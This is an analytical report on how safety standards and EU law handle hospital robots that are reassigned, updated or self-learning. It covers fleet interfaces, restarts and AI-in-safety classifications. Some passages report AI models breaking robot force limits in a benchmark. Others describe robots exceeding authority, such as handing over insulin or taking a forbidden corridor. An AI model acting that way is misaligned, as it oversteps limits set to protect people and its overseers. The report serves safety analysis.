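On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), with comments open until 9 December. At least three are for humanoids, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. These are proposals to write standards, so stop requirements may still be some way off. They would fit most naturally in the electrical and mechanical standards.

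*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes the planned content of only one of the three standards in detail, the ethics standard. That standard would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, and the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The one-touch control is a kind of stop, but it withdraws permission for only one behaviour, and the robot is still allowed to walk.

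Other Chinese work is broader. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft guideline from August calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, describes planned industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30 per cent of the inspection points. Humanoids are likely to find it awkward to kneel in those places. The contents list of CSEE's *电力机器人安全通用要求*, a draft for power-industry robots in general, does include safe stop functions, in the same chapter as the management of operating permissions.

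### What a restart does not check

Suppose the dispatcher has sent the stockroom robot into the visitors' corridor, and a visitor presses the robot's emergency stop because the robot is heading for someone on crutches. A porter arrives, sees that the person has moved on, releases the button and starts the robot. The porter has followed the restart procedure, and the robot continues down the corridor. The restart restored all the authority that the stop had withdrawn, including the authority to carry out the order that caused the problem.

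The rules require some checks of the surroundings. The person who resets the robot must be able to see the danger zone, and the Machinery Regulation's conditions for control positions protect anyone still inside it. These checks establish whether anyone is in the way at that moment, but not whether the robot's risk assessment covered its location.

The provision closest to covering the task is the Regulation's rule on deliberate starting. It also applies to restarts and to significant changes in operating conditions, with the same exception for automatic mode. A deliberate action shows that someone wanted the robot to move, but the porter may not know what it will do next. The restart interlock clauses in ISO 10218 might go further, although Hartmann and colleagues don't mention any check there of the task or of who commands the robot.

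The strictest rule about who may return authority comes from maintenance. Under the US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, workers who service a machine put their own locks on its power supply. Before the power returns, someone must inspect the area and make sure everyone is clear, and normally only the person who fitted a lock may remove it. If the shift changes mid-job, the employer must have a procedure for the orderly transfer of that protection. The rule therefore requires a handover between people, which the Machinery Regulation's sections on control systems do not. But it covers servicing, so it would not apply to the porter in the corridor, and although it protects the workers at the machine, it does not address what job the machine will do afterwards.

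Checking the task, place and commander at every restart would be excessive for a robot that pauses whenever someone walks past. A stop by the scanner usually means only that a person was in the way, so a supplier could reasonably let the robot continue afterwards. An emergency stop means that someone judged the robot's behaviour to be wrong, and the controller has no record of why. In that case, the supplier could reasonably make the robot drop its current order until the dispatcher confirms it. The same confirmation would make sense after a long shutdown, or when the robot restarts somewhere other than where it stopped.

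## Giving the robot a new task, tool or workplace

*Reassignment* means changing a robot's task, its workplace or the party that commands it while the robot is in service. A new commander has to get past the lock between control stations. There may be no such check on a new task or workplace, because the robot can often take it on with the same mode, settings and safeguards. Whether the robot is still safe then depends on exactly what its pre-service assessment covered.

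### The robot application

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 applies to a *robot application*. ISO (2025) defines this as a machine made up of the robot system, the workpieces, the task program, and the machinery and equipment that support the application and its intended tasks. The robot system is only the robot, its tool, and whatever the tool needs to work, such as a camera.

The 2011 edition focused on the robot system. Hartmann and colleagues think the broader term, "application", is closer to reality because the risk comes from the whole process. It also means that a new task can change what was assessed. If the stockroom robot starts carrying glass bottles instead of bandages, the robot system stays the same, but the application changes because the workpieces are different.

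ISO illustrates the point by comparing a robot carrying a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with one carrying a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. An assessor who considered only the robot and the weight it lifts would wrongly rank the tissues as the more dangerous load.

The supplier can define the application as a range of tasks, such as moving boxes of dry supplies weighing up to 5 kg from any shelf in the stockroom, and assess the worst case within it. The original assessment then covers an order to move a box from a shelf the robot has never visited, so that order does not create a new application. A wide range gives the hospital more freedom later but requires more work from the supplier at the start.

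The definition doesn't mention where the robot works, but the integrator has to consider the characteristics of the cell in the risk assessment. These include physical boundaries, access and ergonomics, which the 2011 edition called layout design.

### A longer gripper

A new tool changes the robot system as well as the application. Part 2 has separate headings for setting the payload, for tool-exchange systems and for setting the *tool centre point*, the point on the tool whose position and speed the controller calculates.

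Suppose the hospital fits a gripper that is 20 cm longer, to reach the back of deep shelves, and nobody updates the tool centre point. The controller is still set to a distance of 0.8 m between the tip and the joint it swings around, but the real distance is now 1.0 m. When the controller calculates a speed of 250 mm/s, the tip is moving at about 312 mm/s. The tip can also reach up to 20 cm past a software boundary before the controller detects the crossing. Speed monitoring and the boundary both still work as the supplier validated them, but they use the old gripper's dimensions.

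Some robots change their own tools during a shift. Each tool needs its own settings, and the controller has to identify which tool is on the arm, for example by reading a coded plug in the coupling. If that code selects the speed limit or the boundary, the code is part of the safety function.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Clause 4.2 of Part 2 lists the tasks that a risk assessment must consider. Hartmann and colleagues report that the list has grown from 10 items to 22. The old list dealt mainly with operation, setting and maintenance. The new one covers the whole life of the cell, and the additions include commissioning, software integration, application changes, reinstallation and disposal.

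Application changes and reinstallation are both forms of reassignment, so the integrator has to consider them before the robot enters service. But these are tasks that people perform on or near a robot, so assessing an "application change" may mean protecting the technician who swaps the gripper. The integrator can hardly judge every application that might result, because they don't know what the hospital will want in three years. The new application would still need its own assessment.

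OSHA is more direct about what happens afterwards. In its manual, it tells employers to keep the risk assessment and review it if they make any changes to the robot application, and it sets no minimum size for a change. It explains that a robot moves predictably as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay constant, but that even a small change in either can affect how it moves. The rule applies to weak robots too, since OSHA warns that people can use robots with a payload of only 3 kg in very dangerous applications.

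The manual also notes that an arm on a mobile base can move from one application to another. It calls for separate assessments even for identical robots in one plant, so a mobile robot serving three workstations presumably needs an assessment for each one, finished before the robot first works there.

### Where ISO 10218 stops

A reassignment can also take a robot outside the standard that its supplier used. The scope of Part 2 lists uses to which the standard doesn't apply at all. It separately lists hazards that the standard doesn't cover, although the basic requirements still apply to the rest of the application.

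| Boundary in ISO 10218-2 | What falls outside | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use or healthcare of a person | The whole application | Giving a patient medicine |
| Lifting or transporting people | The whole application | Helping a patient out of bed |
| Service robots to which the public can have access | The whole application | Guiding visitors to a ward |
| Access by the public or by non-working adults | The related hazards | Carrying supplies along a visitors' corridor |
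| Mobility of a robot on a mobile platform | The related hazards | The base driving into someone |
| Dangerous loads, such as acids | The related hazards | Carrying acid-based descaler |
| Hygienic requirements | The related hazards | Working in a sterile store |

A robot used in a hospital can still fall within the standard's scope. ISO notes that laboratory automation doesn't count as medical use or healthcare, so an arm that loads blood samples into an analyser can be covered. The standard is for an *industrial environment*, a workplace where public access is restricted or where members of the public wouldn't reasonably be expected during the intended tasks. ISO's examples include warehousing and logistics, so a locked stockroom fits well.

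ISO's definition of an industrial robot also includes arms fixed to mobile platforms. Part 2 therefore arguably covers the stockroom robot's arm while it picks boxes off a shelf, but another standard, such as ISO 3691-4, has to cover the driving.

### From the stockroom to the corridor

Suppose a hospital dispatcher is short of porters and sends a stockroom robot to a ward through the visitors' corridor. In the stockroom, the supplier can cite one standard for the robot's arm and another for its base, but neither covers the hazards of public access in the corridor. The closest match is the unfinished revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots.

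Using a robot outside a standard's scope is not illegal in itself. The hospital still has its duties as an employer, and it now has to work out for itself how to make the robot safe around visitors. Distances and speeds that suited trained staff may not suit a child who runs up to the robot.

The boundary can even depend on the time of day, because ISO ties the industrial environment to the intended tasks. At night, when visiting hours are over and the outer doors are locked, the hospital could argue that nobody would reasonably expect the public in the corridor, though a patient walking there would weaken that argument.

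Somebody has to notice that the order puts the robot to a new use. The robot's scanner detects people but can't tell a visitor from a stock clerk. The dispatcher sees a list of destinations, which doesn't show that the route to a ward goes beyond what the risk assessment covers. The hospital's safety manager would probably recognise the problem at once, but doesn't see individual delivery orders.

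The supplier, however, could have noticed months earlier. Part 2 also covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. A delivery robot stands next to a corridor in a hospital that is often short of porters, so somebody will sooner or later send it into the corridor. EU law ranks warnings below protective measures, so if the supplier should have foreseen this, a line in the handbook saying "stockroom only" is not enough, and a door that the robot can't open would be better.

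### How fleet software assigns a task

Most dispatchers enter a job and leave the fleet manager to choose a robot and a route. VDA 5050, from the German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA, is a widely known interface between fleet managers and robots. Version 3.0 came out in 2026 and, according to VDA (2026), is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths.

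VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out how an order works:

1. The fleet manager holds a map of points and the links between them. The map can include restrictions on which robots may use which links.
2. It sends the robot an order with the points and links to follow. It doesn't send the restrictions, but leaves out any link that this robot may not use.
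3. It releases the first part of the route. The robot must stop at the end of that part unless the fleet manager releases more.
4. The robot accepts or rejects the order.

The robot must reject an order if the message is malformed or out of date, if it requires an action the robot can't perform, or if the robot can't reach one of the points. It must also reject an order while it is busy with another one, is in an unsuitable mode, or lacks the right map. These checks cover whether the robot can carry out the order, not whether it is allowed to. The restrictions on where it may go are in the fleet manager, and the robot never receives them.

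A robot without a map of the corridor has to refuse, but the fleet manager can also tell it to download and enable one. Whoever extends the robot's territory can therefore remove the barrier of the missing map in the same session.

Calling the robot back is harder than sending it. The fleet manager can't change any part of the route it has already released. It can cancel the order, but VDA considers cancellation unreliable because wireless messages can get lost. A robot that loses its connection carries on to the last released point. If the fleet manager has released the whole corridor at once, the robot may drive to the far end even if a dispatcher notices the mistake ten seconds later. Releasing the corridor a few metres at a time would limit how far the robot goes.

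### Forbidden zones and orders that survive a stop

VDA 5050's zones are a better way to keep a robot out of the corridor. The fleet manager can send the robot a set of zones, and two types restrict entry. A robot must not enter a *blocked* zone, even if its order contains released points there. If it is inside one, it must stop and report a critical error. To enter a *release* zone, it must request access and wait for the fleet manager to grant it. The grant can expire, and the zone's settings determine whether a robot still inside then stops, continues or leaves.

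A release zone comes close to a check of authority at the moment of entry. The hospital could make the corridor a release zone and have the fleet manager grant access only when a supervisor confirms that visiting hours are over. However, some robots can't process zones at all, and each robot has to report which types it supports.

Stopping the robot does not necessarily end its task. Under VDA 5050, a robot must never clear its order because of an error, however serious. It clears the order when the fleet manager cancels the order or puts the robot into hibernation, or when the robot enters one of four modes, including manual and service. An emergency stop is not one of these cases. Suppose a porter steers a stuck robot free and then switches it straight back to automatic. The robot continues with its order if the porter steered it in "intervened" mode, but not if the porter used manual mode,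 even though the two modes feel the same to the person steering.

### Message standards without safety requirements

VDA warns that its specification "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". The specification also leaves open how operators, integrators, robot makers and fleet software providers divide responsibility for planning, operation and safety. IFL, the institute that leads its technical development, says in *What is the VDA 5050?* that the robots themselves must comply with local safety standards during operation.

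An international standard on the same subject, ISO 21423, appeared on 14 October 2026. It specifies requirements for communication between industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers, and other equipment such as lifts, alarm systems and automatic doors (ISO, 2026). Its scope states just as plainly that "there are no safety requirements". It excludes navigation and medical applications, and covers only workplaces where the public has restricted access or is not expected, so it doesn't cover the corridor either, although a hospital could use the same messages there.

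It makes sense to keep safety out of a message format. If a robot's safety depended on orders arriving correctly over a wireless network, every router in the building would need a performance level. The robot's own scanner and brakes should protect people whatever order arrives. But they protect people only under the conditions the supplier assumed, and an order can take the robot outside them.

A blocked zone has the same weakness. It will usually catch a mistaken order, but only if ordinary navigation software locates the robot correctly and someone has drawn the zone in the right place. If the assessment depends on the robot never entering the corridor, the supplier also needs a barrier or a safety-rated limit. Robotics 24/7's *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standard Now Available, A3 Announces at Pittsburgh Conference* explains that Part 2 of R15.08 covers fleets as well as single robots,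 which makes it a more natural place for such requirements.

### Robots that take instructions in words

With fleet software, someone has defined the possible jobs in advance, but some newer robots accept spoken or written instructions. A clerk might say, "Take the box with the torn label to the hatch," and an AI model turns the sentence and the camera image into a sequence of movements.

When people instruct a robot in ordinary sentences, it is difficult to say what the task program is. If it is the sequence of movements, each new sentence can create a new program and so a new robot application, which nobody has time to assess before the arm moves. If it is the software that accepts the sentences, the application stays the same, but its intended use has to cover everything that people may ask for. The second reading is more workable, because a supplier can assess a range of objects, places,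 forces and speeds and have a separate safety controller keep the robot within that range.

The model itself is poorly suited to enforcing that range. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) cites ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark of how well AI models understand physical safety. One part tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke such limits at least 30 per cent of the time when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

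Models would have to break safety constraints far less often to meet machinery standards. Suppose a model broke a constraint only once in 10,000 instructions, and staff gave the robot 50 instructions a day. That is one violation every 200 days, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If every violation were dangerous, this rate would be about 200 times the highest that PL d allows.

A robot can also exceed its authority while obeying every physical limit. Eide and Holt describe a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot could fetch and hand over the pen without exceeding any force or speed limit. They argue that it should recognise that giving medicine is outside its authorised role, decline politely and call a nurse. In the terms of ISO 10218-2, the request would turn a delivery job into healthcare of a person and take the whole application outside the standard's scope.

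Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which is promoting its own certification scheme, so they have an interest in finding existing rules inadequate. Their central distinction between capability and permission is still sound. Their scheme would tie each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site. Evidence from a controlled industrial site would not count towards permission to work in an institution such as a care home.

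### Is reassignment already covered?

One view is that the rules already cover reassignment. The supplier states an intended use, and any other use needs a new assessment before it starts. OSHA's advice to review the assessment after any change supports this view, as does ISO's inclusion of application changes in its list of tasks. If so, the dispatcher broke a clear rule, much like someone who drives a warehouse forklift onto a public road.

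The other side replies that the rule assumes someone has time to make an assessment. Under OSHA's own procedure, a leader who knows the process assembles a team that includes workers with special expertise, and arranges meetings that all of them can attend. When the assessment is finished, each member signs it, and the employer makes it available to everyone affected. This could easily take a week, whereas the dispatcher chose a destination in a few seconds.

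Evidence from supervised operation takes even longer to gather. For a robot working with some independence in an institution, Eide and Holt propose at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. At the 400-hour minimum, that means at most one intervention in 50 eight-hour days. They concede that nobody has validated these figures.

They also claim, too broadly, that no existing framework has put the difference between what a robot can do and what it may do into operational form. A stated intended use limits what a robot may do, and OSHA's separate assessment for each application ties that limit to a place. But both take effect through people and documents, mostly before the robot starts work, and the robot can still accept an order that contradicts them.

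In the corridor case, the first side has a good answer to the concern about time. Refusing an order takes no time. The hospital only has to keep the robot in the stockroom until someone has done an assessment, and make that afternoon's delivery another way. The hospital can still use delivery robots under the rule, and if it wants one among visitors, it can buy one whose supplier assessed it for that. Eide and Holt mention that the manufacturer Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries with its Moxi robot.

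The rule applies only to a dispatcher who knows that the corridor is a new use. This dispatcher doesn't know, and the first side has no good answer to that problem. A restriction in the fleet manager would solve it and take only a few minutes to configure, because places are easy to mark on a map. But neither VDA 5050 nor ISO 21423 makes anyone responsible for entering the restriction.

A change of workpiece is harder to catch. Suppose the dispatcher orders the robot to move a carton of acid-based descaler from the usual shelf to the usual hatch. A dropped carton could burn someone, and Part 2 does not cover the hazards of such loads. But the order appears to satisfy an intended use of "picking boxed supplies", because the robot stays in the locked room, crosses no zone and lifts a box of ordinary weight. The supplier could limit the robot to approved stock codes, so that the fleet manager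 rejects the order.

No list of codes will help when a clerk points at a leaking carton and tells an instruction-following robot to move it. The second side is right here, because new tasks arrive faster than any team could assess them, and a robot that refused every unfamiliar task would be much less useful. The supplier can still assess classes of task in advance and have the robot call a person when a request falls outside them, but the robot must then reliably recognise when that happens. It can check a carton's weight with a sensor in the gripper, though a wet label may be its only evidence of what is inside.

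## Software updates and machines that learn

A software update can give a robot a new ability without changing its hardware. On Monday the stockroom robot could pick up only boxes, but after that night's update it can also grasp soft bags, such as bags of saline. European Union law treats this as a change to the machine, and the rules for such changes are more detailed than those for a new task or workplace. Special rules also apply to machines that change their own behaviour by learning.

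The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains the rules on both software updates and machines that learn. Its official consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes an amendment on supply emergencies, but predates the amendment that matters for AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That amendment, in force since 27 July, obliges the European Commission to add requirements for AI. It doesn't change the existing rules on updates and learning machines, so the May text is still correct on those.

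### Keeping track of the installed software

Point 1.1.9 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence when someone changes its software or configuration, with or without permission.

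After the update, the hospital's safety manager can therefore compare the installed version with the one in the last risk assessment. A difference shows that the software has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. The Regulation doesn't require the hospital to check, because it places these duties on the manufacturer.

A European standard on this subject, EN 50742, has reached its final draft, according to IBF Solutions. Many in the industry wanted the EU to postpone the legal requirements, but in April the European Commission did not foresee a delay, according to the minutes in its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

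### Is the grasping update a substantial modification?

An update has much larger consequences if it is a *substantial modification*, because whoever makes one takes on a manufacturer's duties. The definition in Article 3 has several elements, and a change must meet all of them:

| Element | The update for soft bags |
|---|---|
| Someone modifies the machine by physical or digital means | Met, since an update is a digital change |
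| The machine is already on the market or in service | Met |
| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change | Depends on who wrote the update, and perhaps on when they planned it |
| The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | Probably met, since a leaking bag can make the floor slippery |
| The hazard or risk requires certain protective measures | Depends on the remedy |

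If the hospital buys the grasping skill from an outside software company, the robot's manufacturer probably did not plan for it. If the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered soft bags as a later extension, the update is not a substantial modification, however much it changes. A supplier can therefore assess future updates in advance, much as makers of medical devices can submit change plans for approval.

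An update is harder to classify if the manufacturer writes it two years after the sale, having never considered bags before. The definition doesn't state when the manufacturer must have foreseen the change. Read literally, it seems to exempt every update that a manufacturer writes for its own robots, because nobody writes an update without planning it. But then a manufacturer could turn a box-picking robot into something quite different without a new conformity assessment. It would make more sense to ask what the manufacturer had planned when it sold the robot. Annex III takes that approach to learning machines by requiring the risk assessment to cover the hazards of their intended evolution that are foreseeable when they go on the market.

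The last element is the narrowest. The new hazard or risk must require one of two things:

- guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system;
- additional protective measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

If the bags sometimes slip out of the gripper and the remedy is a tray to catch them, the update is not a substantial modification, because a tray doesn't affect the safety control system. Lowering the speed while the robot carries bags probably doesn't make the update a substantial modification either, since it changes a setting without adding a guard or a protective device. Adding a sensor that detects a slipping bag and triggers a protective stop does, because someone has to connect the sensor to the safety controller. Adding a counterweight also does if a heavy bag swinging from the arm could tip the robot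 over.

Whether an update meets the definition therefore depends more on the remedy than on how much the risk has grown. A dangerous update falls outside the definition if slowing the robot down makes it safe, while a milder one is covered if it needs a new sensor. An update outside the definition can still injure someone, and the hospital keeps its duties as an employer.

Official guidance on the definition of substantial modification is not ready. By April 2026, the editorial group drafting the Commission's guide to the Regulation had held two meetings on the subject and described progress as slow (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026).

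### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer for the purposes of the Regulation. They must assess the machine, prepare the technical documentation and declare on their sole responsibility that it conforms. If a risk assessment shows that the change affects only one machine in a larger assembly, these duties apply only to that machine. People who modify their own machine for private use are exempt, but this exemption does not cover hospitals.

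The Regulation doesn't define "carries out", so it may be unclear who carried out a modification made by an overnight update. The software company wrote and sent the update, but a hospital technician may have pressed "install". If the robot installs updates automatically, the software company seems the better candidate, because nobody at the hospital did anything. If the hospital chose the skill from a catalogue after the robot's supplier had advised against it, the hospital seems the better candidate. A contract can settle who pays for the assessment, but it can't change who is legally the manufacturer.

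Importers and distributors count as manufacturers more easily. Under Article 17, they do so if they modify a product already on the market in a way that *might* affect its compliance. So if the local distributor installs the grasping skill, the hospital doesn't need to show that the skill requires a new sensor.

A substantial modification can also bring an old robot under the new Machinery Regulation. A robot sold in 2026 only had to comply with the old Machinery Directive, and it can stay in use after the Regulation applies in January 2027. But if a software company substantially modifies it in 2028, the company must declare that the robot meets the Regulation, including the requirements on software that did not exist when the robot was built.

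### Limits that the machine may not change

Some robots also change without an update. Suppose the stockroom robot records how each bag moved in its gripper and uses the records to improve its grip. After a month it handles bags differently, although nobody has installed an update.

Point 1.2.1 of Annex III restricts such changes. For all control systems, whether or not they learn, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then modify the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

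The robot may therefore learn a quicker order for visiting the shelves, but it must not learn to shorten its scanner field at the quiet end of the aisle, because a shorter field might not protect someone who walks in unexpectedly. The rule gives legal force to the engineering practice of letting a planner choose freely within limits it can't alter. It also applies to people, so the control system should stop a technician from raising the speed cap beyond the assessed limit.

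Three further requirements apply only to machines that can work at different levels of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving".

The control system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. If the stockroom robot learns that it can reach the hatch faster by cutting through the corridor, the control system has to prevent it from taking that route.

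This requirement is the closest the Regulation comes to a check of authority during operation. As worded, it applies whether the robot chose the corridor itself or a dispatcher sent it there, because the control system causes the movement in both cases. If the risk assessment defines the movement space as the stockroom, a self-evolving robot should refuse the dispatcher's order. Under this requirement, a robot that doesn't learn need not refuse the order.

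It is less clear who defines the task and the space. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the Oslo law professor Mahler (2024) points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change frequently. A software update or a new arm may also require a wider definition. Mahler expects the details to be set in standards. If the hospital could redefine the space by drawing a new zone on a screen, the requirement would not protect people in the corridor. It would be safer to let the hospital choose only a space within the one the manufacturer assessed.

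**Recorded decisions.** The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. This requirement covers a network that decides whether the aisle is clear of people, but probably not one that only chooses how to grip a bag.

The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the data must be, which greatly affects how much storage is needed. Suppose the robot makes ten such decisions a second for 16 hours a day. At 100 bytes each, a year of decisions takes up about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. If the robot also stores the camera image behind each decision, at 100 kilobytes an image, it needs about 21 terabytes. An investigator would need the images to see why the network failed to detect the clerk, because the other data would show only that it classified the aisle as clear. But storing the images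 means the hospital would hold a year of pictures of its staff. Mahler notes that data protection law also limits how long anyone may keep personal data.

People must be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. An emergency stop alone is hardly enough, because a robot that has learned a bad grip will use that grip again after the restart. A supplier could meet the requirement by keeping the last approved version of the software on the robot, so that a technician can restore that version and switch learning off.

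Annex III also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to give its operators understandable information about what it is going to do and why. In the corridor case, a message such as "going to Ward 4 by the visitors' corridor" might be enough for a dispatcher to notice the mistake.

### Which learning systems need an outside assessor

Most robot makers assess their own machines. Annex I, Part A, of the Regulation lists six categories for which they can't, and two of them concern learning:

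- safety components, sold separately, that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
- machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately.

For machinery with an embedded system, only that system needs outside assessment, so the rest of the robot can follow the usual procedure. A notified body does the assessment, and the manufacturer chooses whether that body examines a sample of the design, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, or checks each machine individually.

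A system belongs in these categories only if it ensures a safety function, as a network does when it detects people in the aisle and controls when the robot may speed up. The network that learns to grip bags doesn't ensure a safety function as long as a separate safety controller limits the arm's force and speed.

The requirements in point 1.2.1 apply more broadly, because they depend on the machine's behaviour and don't mention safety functions. A robot that learns only how to grip bags must therefore stay within its defined task and movement space, but its manufacturer can confirm this without a notified body.

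Manufacturers with certificates under the old Directive can keep using them until they expire. But if new requirements on AI or cybersecurity apply to the product, the European Commission expects a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

### Does a fixed model count as self-evolving?

The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, and people who work with it disagree about what the term covers. The narrow reading includes only learning that continues after the sale, while the broad reading also includes pre-trained networks with fixed parameters. Most neural networks in robots learn only before the sale. The developer trains the network on examples, fixes its parameters and installs it, and the network then stays the same until someone installs a new version.

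Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) defends the broad reading, arguing that the risk comes from how machine learning produces behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. A fixed network still responds to situations that its developers never showed it, and nobody can trace its response through lines of code as they could with an ordinary program. Intertek is a testing company that sells AI assessments, so it would gain business from this reading.

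Intertek doesn't base its argument on the Regulation's exact wording, but the text gives it some support. Mahler reports that recital 54 justifies the stricter rules by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and fixed networks depend on data and are opaque too. Article 6 also places a category of high-risk machinery in Part A if standards are lacking or if the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, and both are true of fixed networks. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions systems that may adapt "after deployment", and the Machinery Regulation has no similar wording. This is weak evidence, because the EU adopted the AI Act a year later.

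The Regulation's wording better supports the narrow reading. In ordinary language, something that stays the same until a person replaces it doesn't evolve by itself. The risk assessment must cover an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests that the behaviour changes in service. Point 1.2.1 refers to the machine's own "learning phase", whereas a developer usually trains a fixed network on a computer before the machine exists. Annex I describes systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If every trained network were self-evolving, the words "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" would be redundant.

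Mahler also seems to intend the narrow meaning. He uses "self-learning" for the same idea, and his example is a robot that avoids obstacles better as it gains experience. But he doesn't discuss fixed networks, so his article is limited evidence on the dispute.

The narrow reading therefore fits the wording better, but the broad reading is closer to the reasons behind it, because a person detector that misses someone in a wheelchair is equally dangerous whether it learned that error in a laboratory last year or while working in a corridor last week.

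The Commission has not settled the matter. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI in safety functions, so the leader of its subgroup wrote a basic proposal for the others to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* tracks the progress of the Commission's guide to the Regulation. By 11 November the Commission had released four chapters, including one on software corruption, but the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI. The Commission still planned to publish the whole guide by the end of the year. The guide will not be binding, and a court could read the Regulation differently.

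Notified bodies need an answer sooner because they have to decide whether to accept such products for assessment. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a list from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes sheet 00.513 on these two categories. A manufacturer with a fixed network in a safety function should read that sheet before choosing a procedure.

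The dispute matters less for devices that detect people and are sold separately, because Part B of Annex I also lists them. The manufacturer of such a device can assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until such standards exist for AI, a separately sold person detector with a fixed network will probably need a notified body under either interpretation.

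Which reading applies matters much more when a robot maker develops the detector and builds it into its own robot. Part B doesn't seem to cover that case, because the detector is never sold separately. The robot maker needs a notified body for the detector on the broad reading, but can do the assessment itself on the narrow one. The reading also determines whether the law requires a robot with a fixed network to stay within its defined task and movement space, and therefore to refuse the corridor.

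### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the product needs third-party assessment under the law for that type of product. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements for high-risk AI would have applied to it directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

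The July amendment moved machinery to Section B. Little of the Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, apart from the rule that classifies it as high-risk and a new article on testing in real conditions. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI under the Act and for the complete machine.

The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union chose the same date for the Act's own rules on high-risk AI in other products, so machinery doesn't get a longer exemption.

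They must also reflect the Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These rules could matter most for robots that change in service, because the Machinery Regulation mainly applies when a robot is sold or first used. The manufacturer of a learning person detector, for example, would have to check whether it had begun to miss people after a year in the stockroom, instead of waiting for an accident. How far this duty goes will depend on what the Commission writes.

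The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of "safety component". Its recitals exclude AI that serves only to assist users, optimise performance, automate work or add convenience, and the grasping skill mostly automates work. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a network that might mistake a clerk's gloved hand for a bag could qualify. But the network would be high-risk only if the law also required third-party assessment, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require that for a network that ensures no safety function.

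The dispute over fixed networks therefore also affects how the AI rules apply. If a fixed person detector built into a robot does not need assessment by a notified body, it may not count as high-risk either, and the requirements that the Commission adds by 2028 may not cover it.

Other AI on a robot stays directly under the AI Act. Mahler gives the example of software that recognises emotions, which the Act restricts in the workplace whether it runs on a robot or a laptop. If the hospital used the robot's camera to judge whether stock staff were in a bad mood, moving machinery to Section B would not change that restriction.

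The article on testing lets member states allow manufacturers to test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions, under a national framework that the state has notified to the Commission. A supplier might then be able to test a self-learning person detector in a working stockroom before the detector's assessment is complete. The general machinery rules would still apply to the test.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

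Engineers need a way to show that a learned safety function is reliable enough. The usual standards deal with software faults by controlling how people write, review and test code. This works poorly for a neural network, because no programmer wrote the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers a way to organise the problem. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers to develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

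- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the AI the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report separately grades how the AI is used, so the same neural network can be acceptable in one part of a robot and not in another. At the most demanding level, the AI makes decisions within the safety function. At the least demanding level, the AI is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because the designer has separated the two. The stockroom robot's aisle-watching network would be at the top of this scale. Its grasping network could be near the bottom if a separate controller limits the arm.

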